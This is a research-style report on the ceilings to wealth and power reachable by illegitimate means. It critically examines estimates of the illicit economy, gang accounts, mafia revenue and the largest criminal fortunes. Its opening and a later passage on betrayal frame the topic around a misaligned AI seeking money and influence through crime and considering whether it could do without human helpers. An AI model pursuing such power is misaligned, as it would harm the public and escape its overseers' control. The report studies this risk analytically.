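# Upper limits on wealth and power reachable through illegitimate means

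## Illegitimate means, power and what a ceiling would be

Crime, fraud and unlawful force have made some people very rich and given others control of neighbourhoods, provinces and occasionally a whole country. How far such means can take someone is a question for criminologists, economists and political scientists, and recently for AI safety researchers too. Some researchers worry that a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might try to gain money and influence in the same ways. Human history provides the only long record of such attempts.

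In *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, Pietschmann and Walker (2011) estimate the proceeds of all crime at about $2.1 trillion for 2009, but urge caution about the figure. Yet no known drug lord or fraudster has used such money to found a national government that lasted and that others accepted as entitled to rule. Each criminal's share may be far smaller than the total suggests. Money of this kind may also not buy what a ruler needs.

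### Illegal and illegitimate

People may call an act illegitimate because the law in force forbids it or because those affected do not accept it as rightful. *Illicit Flows and Criminal Things* (van Schendel and Abraham, 2005) draws much the same distinction in its work on cross-border trade. It uses "illegal" for what the law prohibits and "illicit" for what society finds unacceptable, and treats both categories as open to dispute and change. Social acceptance is harder to establish than legality because, as van Schendel has pointed out, group norms are not codified and outsiders often cannot find out what they are.

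South Africa's government in 1976 was hated, but it ruled legally under the laws of its own state, and its police had jailed millions of Africans under those laws. On 9 November of that year the UN General Assembly (1976) proclaimed the regime "illegitimate" and denied its right to represent the South African people. The same resolution reaffirmed the legitimacy of the struggle to seize power from that government "by all possible means", although South African law made that struggle a crime.

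The opposite had happened in Portugal two years earlier. Shortly after midnight on 25 April 1974, a radio station played the song *Grândola, Vila Morena* as the signal for officers of the Armed Forces Movement to leave their barracks and overthrow the government. They ended what was then, according to *The 25 April 1974 Revolution and Its Impact in Portugal*, the longest-surviving dictatorship in western Europe. No law allowed this, but the assembly that wrote the 1976 constitution credited the officers in its preamble with having "reflected the deepest feelings of the Portuguese people" (Constitute Project, *Portugal 1976 (rev. 2005)*).

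In this report, "illegitimate means" covers both complaints. It refers to any way of gaining wealth or power that breaks the law in force at the time or that the people affected do not accept as rightful. Later law doesn't count, because a successful usurper can rewrite it and declare himself innocent. By this definition, the Portuguese officers used illegitimate means, even though they opened the way to a legitimate government. "Illicit economy" is a narrower term for production, trade and taking that the law forbids, such as drug trafficking, theft and fraud. Unlike van Schendel and Abraham's usage, this definition depends only on the law. It excludes legal work that people hide from the tax office.

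The Portuguese case also shows that people can take a country by unlawful force. But the officers already held commands in the state's army, and much of the public welcomed them. There seems to be no recorded case of anyone who started with a criminal's money doing the same.

### Power and legitimacy

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that a person can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. He also defined a narrower concept, translated as imperative control, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. A smuggler who bribes a customs officer has power over one container, while a finance minister who changes the tariff has imperative control over every customs officer in the country. Governing means having imperative control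 over a great many people on a great many matters.

Weber argued that anyone who wants such control normally needs a staff that can be relied on to carry out general policy as well as particular orders. He thought that purely material ties between a chief and his staff are relatively unstable, and that even adding custom, affection and shared ideals does not make them reliable enough. Normally there is also a belief that the chief is entitled to command. Weber found three grounds for that belief: the legality of the rules under which the chief holds office, long tradition, and devotion to an exceptional person, which he called charisma. A drug trafficker begins with no secure claim to legality or tradition. He can rely on charisma, but Weber expected it to fade if a leader went for long without success or failed to benefit his followers. A trafficker can also run for election, and the office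 he wins may be legal even if his campaign money is not.

Legitimacy here means that subjects, officials or other states accept that a ruler or owner is entitled to the position held. This is a descriptive idea, about what people believe. Philosophers often want a normative one, about whether the ruler really has the right to rule, and they call a ruler who merely gets his way an effective or de facto authority. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes Thomas Hobbes's view, which does not separate the two. Hobbes held that people who promise to obey a threatening power create a sovereign as legitimate as any other, so long as he protects them. On this view, a gangster who conquered a country and kept it safe could be its legitimate sovereign. The descriptive idea is the useful one for explaining why rulers last, but it needs a correction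 that the encyclopedia takes from the political theorist David Beetham. He objected that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not merely when people believe it is legitimate. If he is right, a criminal can buy applause with gifts and publicity and still not fit his subjects' ideas of who may rule.

Obedience is poor evidence of acceptance. Weber noted that people also submit out of opportunism, or because they are helpless and see no alternative. He allowed that a ruler can stop even pretending to be legitimate to his subjects if they are helpless and his staff clearly share his interests against them. The apartheid government comes close to this description. When the UN General Assembly called it illegitimate, it had held power for twenty-eight years by the Assembly's own dating, and three permanent members of the Security Council had so far blocked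 a mandatory arms embargo. A government can therefore survive the hatred of most of its subjects while its officials and some foreign states support it.

### Revenue, profit and fortune

Revenue is what a business takes in over a period, before costs. The term "criminal proceeds" means the yearly revenue of crime as a whole. Profit is revenue minus costs. A fortune is what a person owns at one moment, minus debts. Revenue and profit are flows, measured in dollars per year, while a fortune is a stock, measured in dollars.

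Suppose three partners run a smuggling business with revenue of $100 million a year. They pay $70 million to suppliers, couriers, guards and officials, which leaves a profit of $30 million, or $10 million each. Each partner spends $4 million a year and saves $6 million, so after ten years, with no seizures and no interest, each has a fortune of $60 million. A newspaper that compared the business's $100 million revenue with a local factory owner's $80 million fortune would make the smugglers look richer, although each is poorer than the factory owner even after ten years of saving. The result of the comparison also depends on the period over which revenue is counted, since the same business takes in about $8.3 million a month or $1 billion a decade, and that choice has no effect on the size of anyone's fortune.

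Actual estimates can cause the same confusion. Pietschmann and Walker put worldwide cocaine sales in 2009 at $85 billion and "gross profits" at $84 billion, because they subtracted only about $1 billion of production costs, most of which went to farmers in the Andes. Couriers' wages, bribes, protection and lost shipments must still be deducted from the $84 billion, and wholesalers and street dealers across the world share what is left. They estimated that about $53 billion of the $84 billion was available for laundering, which means passing it through the financial system to hide its origin. None of these figures measures one person's fortune. Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, their introduction to a volume of research on mafias and illegal markets, concluded that criminal organisations "are not enormously profitable", which is compatible with a very large total for sales.

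### Three ceilings

A ceiling is either the highest level of wealth or power that anyone is known to have reached by illegitimate means, or the highest that some theory implies anyone could reach. An observed ceiling rises if someone exceeds it, while a theoretical one is only as reliable as the theory behind it. A ceiling might lie in three places, and a criminal can reach any one of them without coming near the others.

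The owner of an illegal business may reach a point where he cannot earn more, however capable he is. His business cannot advertise openly or take a defaulting customer to court, so it may stop growing long before a legal competitor would.

A criminal may earn a great deal and be unable to keep it. Pietschmann and Walker estimate that the authorities seize and freeze much less than 1 per cent of the proceeds laundered through the financial system, and probably around 0.2 per cent. That average includes a vast number of small sums that nobody is looking for, so it is a poor guide to the risk facing a single fortune of several billion dollars, which is hard to hide and worth years of an investigator's time. Partners and rivals can also take money that the state does not.

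A person may also keep an illegitimate fortune but be unable to use it to rule a country. Reuter and Tonry describe criminal groups that bought the tolerance of police and politicians in Mexico and Brazil, an illegal gambling federation that became closely tied to the politics of Rio de Janeiro, and yakuza, members of Japan's criminal syndicates, who did services for the country's ruling party for decades. In some times and places, such groups have controlled people's lives much as a state does. All of this is power in Weber's sense, and some of it is imperative control over a district, but it falls short of a national government. Trying to go further can also make it harder to keep the fortune. Reuter and Tonry trace the destruction of Colombia's Medellín cartel, which Pablo Escobar led, partly to the army's response after the cartel challenged the central government.

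Rulers who loot their countries use their office to get rich. Their fortunes are evidence of how much a person can take and keep by illegitimate means, but not evidence that criminal money can buy a state.

In this report, lasting national power means effective control of a national government for at least five years. The five-year threshold is a choice and doesn't come from any theory of the state. It is about as long as a full electoral term in many countries, and long enough to exclude a group that holds the capital for a few months while its enemies regroup. A one-year threshold would include a regime that collapsed in its second year, while a ten-year threshold would exclude many ordinary elected governments. Any finding that changes when the threshold moves by a year deserves little weight. The threshold measures only control. Whether others accept a ruler needs a separate test, since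 South Africa's apartheid government easily met the threshold.

### Human limits and structural constraints

Human limits and structural constraints are competing explanations for each of these ceilings. Human limits arise because people are mortal, few in number, distractible, open to fear and able to betray one another. Structural constraints come from the setting and bind whoever the actor is. They include assets that a state can seize, contracts that no court will enforce and the need for other people's cooperation.

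If human limits set the ceiling, criminals who are less affected by them should gain noticeably more wealth and power. Patient, disciplined leaders should outdo reckless ones, and organisations that outlive their founders should outgrow those that don't. If structural constraints set the ceiling, very different people should stop at about the same level, and that level should change with the setting, such as when a state weakens or a legislature legalises the product.

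Some evidence already exists on both tests. Mafias such as the Sicilian Cosa Nostra and the Chinese triads are large organisations that have outlived generations of leaders, and Reuter and Tonry report that they are now in sharp decline. That counts against mortality as the main explanation. They also observe that the Netherlands is the main entry point for cocaine and heroin into Europe but has only a modest problem with organised crime, whereas powerful groups have grown up in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, where the state is weak. Both settings have a drug trade, but criminals are much more powerful where the state is weak, as a structural explanation predicts. However, countries differ in many other ways, and a few comparisons cannot separate the effect of a strong state from the effects of everything that goes with it.

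Betrayal is hard to classify because it comes partly from human weakness and partly from a leader's need for helpers. Hundreds of mafiosi changed sides and testified for Italian prosecutors, which can be attributed to human weakness, since frightened men talked to save themselves. But a leader who needs helpers is exposed to their weaknesses even if he has no human weaknesses of his own. Weber's point that a merely paid staff is unreliable applies to such a leader too. An AI's exposure to betrayal would therefore depend largely on whether it could do without human helpers.

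Another possibility, which fits neither heading, is that many rich criminals never wanted to govern. If so, their absence from the list of rulers reflects their aims and is weak evidence of what they could have achieved.

### What the evidence can show

Estimates of the whole illicit economy can show how much money there is to compete for, but not how much any one person gets. Court and financial records can show individual fortunes, though usually at the moment the owner lost them. Economic and political theory can explain why a limit should exist, but other evidence is needed to show that the explanation holds in practice. A case history can show step by step how one attempt failed, but several causes usually act together, and nobody can rerun the case without one of them. Statistical studies can compare many places or periods, but they mostly cover local power because attempts on national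 power are so few. If their premises hold, arguments about AI can show which constraints would also apply to a different kind of actor. Observations of AI systems can test some of those premises at the scale tried so far.

All the evidence on human crime comes from crimes that became known. Reuter and Tonry list the usual sources: journalism, courtroom testimony, surveillance transcripts, offenders' memoirs and police officers' recollections. When a Dutch parliamentary inquiry asked a group of academics to establish what was known about organised crime in the Netherlands, they found that remarkably little was. Such gaps allow exaggeration. In a 1969 book, the criminologist Donald Cressey apparently took seriously the gangster Meyer Lansky's boast that his business was bigger than General Motors.

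The bias affects the three ceilings differently. Thieves who were never caught and fraudsters whose victims never noticed are missing from the data, and the most successful criminals are the most likely to be missing, so the observed ceilings on earning and keeping are lower bounds. Control of a national government is much harder to hide, so the absence of drug lords among presidents is better evidence of a ceiling than their absence from lists of the very rich. Even so, a ruler may have hidden the criminal source of his first money well enough that no historian has found it.

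## Estimates of the illicit economy against legal wealth

Every figure for the world's illicit economy is inferred from indirect evidence, such as drug seizures, unexplained cash or the opinions of detectives. Published estimates range from about 1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent of world output, partly because definitions differ. In the national estimates that Pietschmann and Walker collected, criminal income in the United States in 2000 was 2.3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year), or 8.0 per cent with tax evasion included.

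The figure of 3.6 per cent of GDP means that criminals' receipts equalled that share of world output, not that criminals produced it. A thief who takes a car adds nothing to GDP, because the car already existed, and a drug dealer's sales include the cost of the drugs he bought.

### Three ways to reach a total

The most direct method is to multiply the quantity sold in each illegal market by its price and add up the results. For drugs, researchers can work from production figures, seizures, purity tests and surveys of users. In 2005 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) used such data to estimate that users worldwide spent $322 billion on drugs in 2003. Dealers had bought those drugs at wholesale for $94 billion, and producers had received $13 billion. The retail figure already includes the other two, so adding all three to get $429 billion would count some of the money more than once.

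Few other illegal markets have data this good, so researchers fill the gaps with ratios. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, produced an early example. It started from drug sales of $124 billion in the United States and Europe, and assumed that traffickers laundered about $85 billion of this and that drugs accounted for a quarter of all laundered money. Multiplying by four gave $340 billion, or 2 per cent of world GDP in 1988. This estimate depends heavily on the guess of a quarter. If drugs had made up half of all laundered money, the same sales would have implied 1 per cent of GDP, and if an eighth, 4 per cent.

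Other researchers look for criminal money in official statistics on cash, trade and capital. Vito Tanzi, an economist who published on the subject at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compared the dollars printed with the dollars circulating. He concluded that the American drug trade may have used about $5 billion in cash in 1984. Later estimates of that trade by other methods were far higher. The approach also cannot distinguish traffickers' banknotes from those that families abroad save for fear of devaluation. John Zdanowicz searched American trade records for unusual prices, since a false invoice can move money across a border. His method flags the top and bottom 5 per cent of prices, so it would mark a tenth of all transactions as suspicious even if every trader were honest.

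The third approach uses surveys and statistical models. In 1992 Australia's financial intelligence unit commissioned John Walker, who later co-wrote the UN study, to ask experts what share of the proceeds of each crime offenders laundered. He then built a global model. In the abstract of *How Big is Global Money Laundering?* (1999), he recommends the model because it closely "predicts" a range of expert assessments. This is a weak test because the experts' accuracy is itself in doubt. Walker's estimate for 1998 was $2.85 trillion, or 9.5 per cent of world output. His later work with Brigitte Unger implied 3.4 per cent for 2001.

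Friedrich Schneider, an economist at Linz, treats criminal turnover as an unobservable variable and infers it from supposed causes, such as illegal sales of drugs and weapons, and supposed effects, such as a growing demand for cash. The method can be used for any country with the right statistics. But Pietschmann and Walker object that the choice of causes and effects looks rather arbitrary, and that nobody can test whether the resulting number is related to laundering.

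### The UN study of 2011

Pietschmann and Walker built a new model only for cocaine. They reached their worldwide total of $2.1 trillion for 2009 by pooling other people's estimates in two ways.

Pietschmann and Walker based one estimate on national studies of the United States, Britain, Australia, the Netherlands, Germany and Italy. Criminal proceeds in these countries, excluding tax evasion, averaged 2.5 per cent of GDP when weighted by the size of each economy. Several researchers had found that crime is larger relative to the economy in poorer countries, so Pietschmann and Walker multiplied this average by 1.4 to get a world figure of 3.5 per cent. They took the multiplier from figures by Raymond Baker, the founder of Global Financial Integrity, a group that campaigns against secrecy in international finance.

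Italy raises this result considerably. Its estimate was 7.7 per cent of GDP, against 1.2 to 2.3 per cent for the other five countries, and most of it came from SOS Impresa, an association formed by businesspeople in Palermo to resist protection rackets. Pietschmann and Walker thought the association's figure for drug income, €60 billion, was probably a gross overestimate and replaced it with a drug researcher's figure of €11.4 billion, but they kept the association's figures for other crimes. Without Italy, the weighted average falls to 2.0 per cent, and the same multiplier then gives 2.8 per cent for the world, which lowers the world total by about $400 billion.

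The other route pooled nineteen published worldwide figures, which averaged 3.6 per cent of GDP. Averaging the two routes gives the headline number.

| Route to criminal proceeds, as a share of world GDP | Best estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rich countries, scaled up to the world | 3.5% | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| Nineteen published worldwide figures | 3.6% | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Average of the two | 3.6% | 2.3% | 5.5% |

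This is why people quote the study with two different ranges. The wider one, 2.3 to 5.5 per cent, runs from the average of the low ends to the average of the high ends, allowing for rounding, and has no probability attached to it. The narrower one, 2.7 to 4.4 per cent, is a 95 per cent confidence interval around the mean of the nineteen published figures, although the study's executive summary applies it to the overall total.

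This confidence interval assumes independent measurements of the same thing. Seven of the nineteen figures are Schneider's, for different years, and three come from Britain's National Criminal Intelligence Service. One covers only transnational crime. If each of the ten sources counts once, using the average of its figures, the mean drops to about 3.2 per cent and the interval widens to roughly 2.0 to 4.5 per cent. Even this interval overstates the precision of the estimates, because guesses based on one another can agree closely and all be wrong.

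Pietschmann and Walker found a "surprising convergence" between their groups of estimates. Some of it results from how the estimates were calculated, most plainly in the laundering figure of $1.6 trillion, or 2.7 per cent of GDP, which is the average of four numbers. Two are the results of the two routes multiplied by 70 per cent, the share that FATF had assumed offenders launder. A third combines FATF's old ratio with newer drug data and uses the same 70 per cent.

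The last is Baker's estimate of all "dirty money" crossing borders, at 3.6 per cent of GDP. About two-thirds of that money came from commercial practices such as false pricing, which firms use largely to avoid tax. Yet the $2.1 trillion of proceeds excludes tax evasion, as the UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011) makes clear. The laundering total therefore includes some money that the proceeds total leaves out. Averaging in only Baker's criminal component, about 1.2 per cent of GDP, would lower the laundering estimate to about 2.2 per cent, or $1.25 trillion.

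The figure for transnational organised crime, 1.5 per cent of GDP, was derived differently, from Global Financial Integrity's estimate that twelve markets totalled $650 billion a year. Drugs accounted for $320 billion, counterfeit goods for $250 billion, and the trade in human organs for about $1 billion at most. The group excluded fraud, burglary, extortion and loan sharking because it regarded them as mainly domestic. The total equals 1.1 per cent of GDP in 2009. Since many of its components dated from earlier years, Pietschmann and Walker divided it by average GDP over the decade, which gave 1.5 per cent, and then applied that percentage to 2009 GDP. The result was $870 billion, which is $220 billion more than Global Financial Integrity's total.

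In a 2015 project sponsored by the European Commission, Savona and Riccardi estimated the revenues of organised crime at about 1 per cent of the European Union's GDP. This is somewhat lower than the UN's estimate of 1.5 per cent for transnational organised crime, which is a better comparison than the 3.6 per cent figure because the latter covers all crime, including burglary and fraud. Reuter and Tonry think both studies' estimates are too high.

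Readers easily confuse these categories. In the US Department of Justice's library catalogue, an abstract of Pietschmann and Walker's study gives $1.6 trillion as the amount laundered by transnational organised crime, but the figure in the study is $580 billion.

### The "2 to 5 per cent" figure

The most widely quoted number in the field predates the UN study. On 10 February 1998, Camdessus, then managing director of the IMF, told FATF's members in Paris that "2 to 5 percent of global GDP would probably be a consensus range" for the scale of money laundering at the time (Camdessus 1998, *Money Laundering*). He had just told them that the IMF could not guarantee the accuracy of its figures and that they surely had a better evaluation than he did.

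From 1996, FATF tried to put its own estimate of money laundering on a more scientific footing, holding workshops for the main national and international agencies. Peter Reuter, who worked on the final study, later admitted that the attempt had failed by 2000 because the data did not exist. He and Edwin Truman reviewed the available methods in *Chasing Dirty Money* (2004) and concluded that none gave a figure that was "anything more than an indicative order of magnitude", though they accepted that laundering was large enough to warrant public policy.

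The World Bank traced the 2 to 5 per cent range to a 1996 working paper by Tanzi, but Pietschmann and Walker note that supporting material and a documented method are lacking. Thoumi, an expert quoted in Department of Justice Canada's *Expert Panel on Emerging Crimes*, spent two days at IMF headquarters trying to find someone who could explain the figure, and came away convinced that it had no real basis. He also called the whole exercise nonsense because nobody can really estimate world GDP either. That objection goes too far, because errors in measuring world output are surely small beside a range whose top is two and a half times its bottom.

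The UN study's $1.6 trillion falls inside the range, which the study treats as support for Camdessus. The support is fairly weak because the range was wide, running from $1.2 trillion to $2.9 trillion in 2009, and because one of the four numbers in the UN average traces back to FATF's 2 per cent, which was in circulation long before the speech. The fit also depends on what counts as crime. Money from transnational crime alone would fall below the range, and adding tax and customs offences could push the total above it.

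Despite this, the figure is still repeated. Global Issues' *Stopping Criminals from Laundering Their Trillions* (2019) reports that the United Nations "recently estimated" laundering at 2 to 5 per cent of GDP, or $1.6 trillion to $4 trillion a year, but that percentage range was the IMF director's guess from 1998.

### Nasdaq Verafin's $4.4 trillion

Nasdaq Verafin's *2026 Global Financial Crime Report* (2026) gives a much larger estimate of $4.4 trillion in illicit funds in 2025, equivalent to 3.8 per cent of world GDP. The company's estimate for 2023 was $3.1 trillion. By its calculation, illicit funds grew by 19.2 per cent a year while the world economy grew by 3.6 per cent.

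The research firm Celent and the consultancy Oliver Wyman gathered more than 500 existing estimates and reports from police forces, governments, companies, charities and the press, and extrapolated to countries that had none. They then compared the result with worldwide estimates from bodies such as the IMF and the UN, and rebalanced it using economic data and indices of criminal activity. The method section contains no equations, weights or margins of error, so an outsider cannot repeat the calculation.

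The modellers disclose that they raised older worldwide figures to 2025 levels to allow for economic growth and for "technological advances that abet financial crime". If they did so because they believe technology has increased crime, which may well be true, some of the growth they report is their own assumption.

The total is also broader than the UN's because it includes tax evasion and combines money laundering with the proceeds of the underlying crimes. The laundering estimates cover money flowing both into and out of the banking system. Suppose a dealer sells cocaine for $100, pays $70 into a bank and later transfers the $70 out to buy a car. He has taken in $100, but a count that added the sale, the deposit and the transfer would reach $240. The method section does not explain how much of this repeated counting the model removes. Some omissions lower the total. The model leaves out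 Russia and several other countries, and its laundering estimates miss cash that people carry and money that moves through digital currencies.

About 63 per cent of the $4.4 trillion falls into a residual category of organised crime, fraud, corruption and other offences. The more specific figure for drug trafficking, $1.1 trillion, is easier to check. Pietschmann and Walker thought the world drug market was reasonably put at $200 billion to $400 billion, and rejected an estimate of $910 billion for 2006 as clearly too high. World output in dollars has roughly doubled since 2009. If drug sales had kept pace, they would now be between $400 billion and $800 billion, so the company's figure is high even after allowing for growth.

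The trend is also doubtful. The UN study put criminal proceeds at 3.6 per cent of output in 2009. Nasdaq Verafin's total, which uses a wider definition, works out at about 2.9 per cent for 2023 and 3.8 per cent for 2025. Differences in method explain this sequence more easily than a long lull in crime followed by a sudden boom. Criminal income does not always grow faster than the economy. In the estimates for the United States, criminal income without tax evasion dropped from 4.0 per cent of GDP in 1985 to 2.3 per cent in 2000, as drug use and drug prices fell.

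Nasdaq Verafin sells software that helps banks detect fraud and money laundering, and an alarming total could help it sell more. More than 2,750 financial institutions use the software. This incentive doesn't make the number wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent check, which is difficult because the model is undisclosed. Celent had already estimated worldwide laundering in 2002, at nearly $0.9 trillion, of which only $193 billion came from crimes such as drug trafficking and smuggling. Pietschmann and Walker remarked that the research was aimed less at producing and explaining such estimates than at alerting banks to the training, software and hardware they might need.

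The company warns that illicit flows are not losses, and it estimates fraud losses separately, at $579.4 billion for 2025. But the Payments Association's *The UK's $99B Financial Crime Problem* treats Britain's share of the $3.1 trillion flow as what financial crime "cost" the country in 2023.

### Against legal output and wealth

Even $4.4 trillion is small compared with the legal economy. The company's percentage implies world output of about $116 trillion in 2025, or about $26 for every dollar of illicit funds. On the UN's figures for 2009, the ratio was about 28 to 1. The two calculations differ widely in date, method and definition, but both put illicit funds at a few per cent of world output.

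Wealth is a less direct comparison because it is a stock. Forbes counted 3,428 billionaires in March 2026, with a combined $20.1 trillion, up from $16.1 trillion a year earlier. The $4.0 trillion increase is close to Nasdaq Verafin's gross figure for 2025, but this does not establish that a few thousand people gained nearly as much in one year as all the world's criminals took.

The two numbers measure different things, though. Billionaires' total wealth rises mainly when their shares and companies go up in price, which can happen without any cash changing hands. It also rises when someone new crosses the $1 billion line. The $4.4 trillion is illicit turnover before costs, and may include double counting. If share prices fell by a fifth next year, the billionaires could lose the whole gain, but last year's illicit turnover would be unchanged. Still, by the highest recent estimate, the gross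 yearly flow of illicit money is about a fifth of the wealth of some 3,400 billionaires.

The Boston Consulting Group put the financial assets of the world's households at $111.5 trillion in 2009, of which $7.4 trillion was in offshore centres. The $2.1 trillion of criminal proceeds that year equalled 1.9 per cent of total household financial assets.

A small flow can still build a large stock if people save it. If criminals had saved $1.6 trillion, the UN study's estimate of the money available for laundering, every year for a decade, they would own $16 trillion, about as much as the billionaires on Forbes's 2025 list. None of these studies measures what criminals own, so they cannot rule out a large hidden stock. But there is reason to expect a much smaller one. Levi and Reuter (2006) observe that people who commit serious crimes for money often spend it at once, sometimes conspicuously.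 Those who are disciplined or make vast profits are more likely to save.

### How many people share the money

Reuter and Tonry prefer to compare criminal revenue with company revenue, which at least sets one yearly flow against another. In 2018 seventeen companies each took in more than $200 billion, for a combined total of at least $3.4 trillion. That is nearly four times the UN's estimate of about $900 billion for organised crime worldwide, which used what Reuter and Tonry call a very broad definition. The smallest of the top fifty companies took in $119 billion, so the fifty together took in at least $5.9 trillion, more than Nasdaq Verafin's total for every kind of financial crime seven years later.

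Nobody controls the revenue of crime as a whole, the way a board controls the revenue of each of those companies. German police statistics for 2007 suggest how finely criminal revenue is divided. Police recorded 2.6 million robberies and thefts, with estimated takings of €3.6 billion, or about €1,400 each, and 913,000 frauds averaging about €2,600. Unrecorded crimes would increase both the total and the number of people sharing it.

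Drug money is more concentrated, but much of it still goes to small dealers. Pietschmann and Walker assumed that cocaine traffickers launder only what is left after ordinary living costs. Using estimates of the number of traffickers and the structure of the market, they calculated that 92 per cent of gross wholesale profits were available for laundering, against 46 per cent of gross retail profits. More than half of the retail profit would therefore have gone on the everyday expenses of a very large number of dealers. These figures come from a model, and Pietschmann and Walker say that its assumptions need testing. But if a few people had kept nearly all the profit, the retail figure would have been much higher.

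Reuter and Tonry conclude that organised crime is "almost never" economically important "in any larger scheme of things". They also criticise the estimates of its harm, because measuring that harm would require comparing the real world with an imagined one without organised crime. Nobody knows, for example, what Sicily would look like without the Cosa Nostra. For the world as a whole, their conclusion seems right, because no plausible correction to the estimates would bring criminal revenue anywhere near legal output.

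The claim that the illicit economy is small relative to the legal one is less secure for particular places. Reuter and Tonry themselves cite Paolo Pinotti's estimate that the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, reduced income per head in two southern Italian provinces by about a sixth, though the estimate rests on a long list of arguable assumptions. In Afghanistan, the extreme case, opiate exports to neighbouring countries were worth 46 per cent of GDP in 2006, according to the UN survey that Pietschmann and Walker quote. A group that controlled that trade would have had revenue on the scale of a state's. Germany's whole drug market came to less than half of one per cent of GDP, so a group that controlled all of it would still be a minor force in the German economy.

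## Records of the largest criminal fortunes

Researchers have studied the accounts of one criminal gang and estimated the revenue of several larger groups. Evidence about individual fortunes comes mostly from prosecutors, courts and journalists, whose figures often measure something other than what the criminal owned.

### A gang's own books

The most direct evidence of criminal earnings is a set of accounts that criminals kept for their own use. Levitt and Venkatesh (2000), in *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances*, studied four years of records from one branch of a Chicago street gang that sold crack cocaine. Members earned somewhat more on average than they could have earned legally, but not enough to make up for the danger of the work. Pay was very unequal, and the main financial attraction for those at the bottom was the chance of promotion.

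Levitt later gave the wages in *Freakonomics* (2005), a popular book he wrote with the journalist Stephen Dubner. The branch took in about $32,000 in a typical month, mostly from drugs and partly from members' dues and payments extorted from local businesses. Its leader kept about $8,500 a month, or roughly $100,000 a year and $66 an hour. His officers earned about $7 an hour, and the foot soldiers who sold the drugs earned $3.30, less than the minimum wage. The roughly twenty men who ran the whole gang each made about $500,000 a year. At that rate, one of them would have needed 2,000 years to save $1 billion, even if he had spent nothing.

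These accounts cover one branch of one gang at the retail end of the trade, where margins per dealer are small. The leader's superiors took a share of his revenue, so he may have had reason to under-report it. The accounts are still better evidence than most of what exists for larger groups, where researchers have to work from the size of the market.

### Revenue of the Italian mafias

The press has widely reported the Italian mafias' yearly revenue as €150 billion or €138 billion. *Mythical numbers and the proceeds of organized crime* (Calderoni 2014) traces the origins of both figures and gives its own estimate of €8.5 billion to €13.1 billion.

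The €150 billion figure is about a tenth of Italy's GDP. It comes from academic studies, including one in the Bank of Italy's paper series that estimated the criminal economy at 10.9 per cent of GDP in 2005–2008, based on the demand for cash. That study relied on reported drug and prostitution offences, which depend on police priorities as well as the amount of crime. The same researchers got 6.6 to 8 per cent with a different model. All these estimates covered crime in general, but a parliamentary commission described the €150 billion as mafia turnover, and the European Commission attributed it to the Bank of Italy. In June 2012 the bank's deputy governor urged "extreme caution" with such figures.

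The €138 billion came from SOS Impresa, the anti-racket association whose figures also inflated the UN study's estimate for Italy. The association didn't explain its method. It put the mafias' drug revenue alone at €65 billion, while most other estimates of Italian drug revenue were €6 billion to €9 billion. The UN valued Europe's entire cocaine market at $35.6 billion.

Calderoni started with the revenue that all offenders earned from nine criminal activities, about €22.9 billion a year. He then assumed how much of each activity mafias could control, such as 40 to 80 per cent of cocaine sales and all extortion. He reduced these shares in regions where mafias were weaker, using an index of mafia murders, prosecutions, confiscated assets, dissolved town councils and known groups. He divided the money between the mafias according to how many groups each had in a region. The resulting estimates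 were €3.1 billion to €4.8 billion a year for the Camorra, from the Naples area, €2.6 billion to €4.1 billion for the 'Ndrangheta, and €1.5 billion to €2.3 billion for the Sicilian Cosa Nostra.

Calderoni concedes that the market shares may look like "informed guesswork". Extortion makes up about half of the mafias' revenue in his results partly because he assigned all extortion revenue to them. The estimate leaves out corruption in public contracts and match-fixing, and because it adds up revenue by Italian region, it misses what the 'Ndrangheta earns abroad. Even if the true figure were three times his upper estimate, it would be less than a third of either press figure. Calderoni recalls an official at an international organisation whispering to the researchers that they could have produced higher numbers.

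Nobody owns the revenue of a whole mafia either. The Camorra is a collection of clans that often fight one another, and attempts to unite them have mostly failed. Its €3.9 billion midpoint is therefore the combined revenue of many separate businesses, before costs.

### Revenue of the Mexican traffickers

US government reports put the combined wholesale drug revenue of Mexican and Colombian traffickers at $18 billion to $39 billion a year. *Reducing Drug Trafficking Revenues and Violence in Mexico* (Kilmer, Caulkins and colleagues, 2010) estimated the Mexican groups' export revenue at about $6.6 billion, with $1.5 billion from marijuana and $5.1 billion from cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine.

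This estimate is based on what American users spent. For cocaine, spending of $30 billion at $145 per pure gram implies that users consumed about 207 tonnes of pure cocaine. At the 82 per cent purity typical of the border, smugglers carried 252 tonnes. Wholesalers near the border paid about $17,000 a kilogram, so all cocaine exporters together took in $4.3 billion, about a seventh of what users paid. The rest went to people further down the chain, inside the United States. If Mexican groups carried 80 per cent of the cocaine, they received $3.4 billion.

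Some of the higher figures rest on implausibly large quantities. A newspaper claimed that Mexican cartels could be selling $20 billion of marijuana a year in the United States. This figure appears to come from multiplying a Mexican government production estimate of 35 million pounds by a markup of $525 a pound, then rounding up. Thirty-five million pounds is three times the UN's upper estimate of total American marijuana consumption.

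The gap is also partly due to differences in what each figure includes. The official range also covers Colombian groups. Kilmer and colleagues left out sales deeper inside the United States, along with kidnapping, extortion and oil theft, because they found no credible data. They cite a survey in which 94 per cent of Mexican nationals imprisoned in the United States for selling drugs reported no link to any organisation. This suggests the cartels may not control much of the inland trade, although prisoners have good reason to deny belonging to a cartel.

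Seven major organisations dominated the Mexican trade in 2009. If they had shared the $6.6 billion equally, each would have received about $940 million before paying suppliers, smugglers, gunmen and officials.

### The largest known fortunes

This table lists some of the largest figures that prosecutors, journalists and campaigners have linked to people who gained wealth illegitimately, or allegedly did so, but only some of these figures measure a person's fortune.

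| Person | Amount | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pablo Escobar | More than $2 billion | A magazine's estimate of his net worth in 1987 |
| Joaquín Guzmán | $12.6 billion | Drug sales over about 25 years, before costs |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | About $26 billion | Peak paper value, mostly of stakes in his own businesses |
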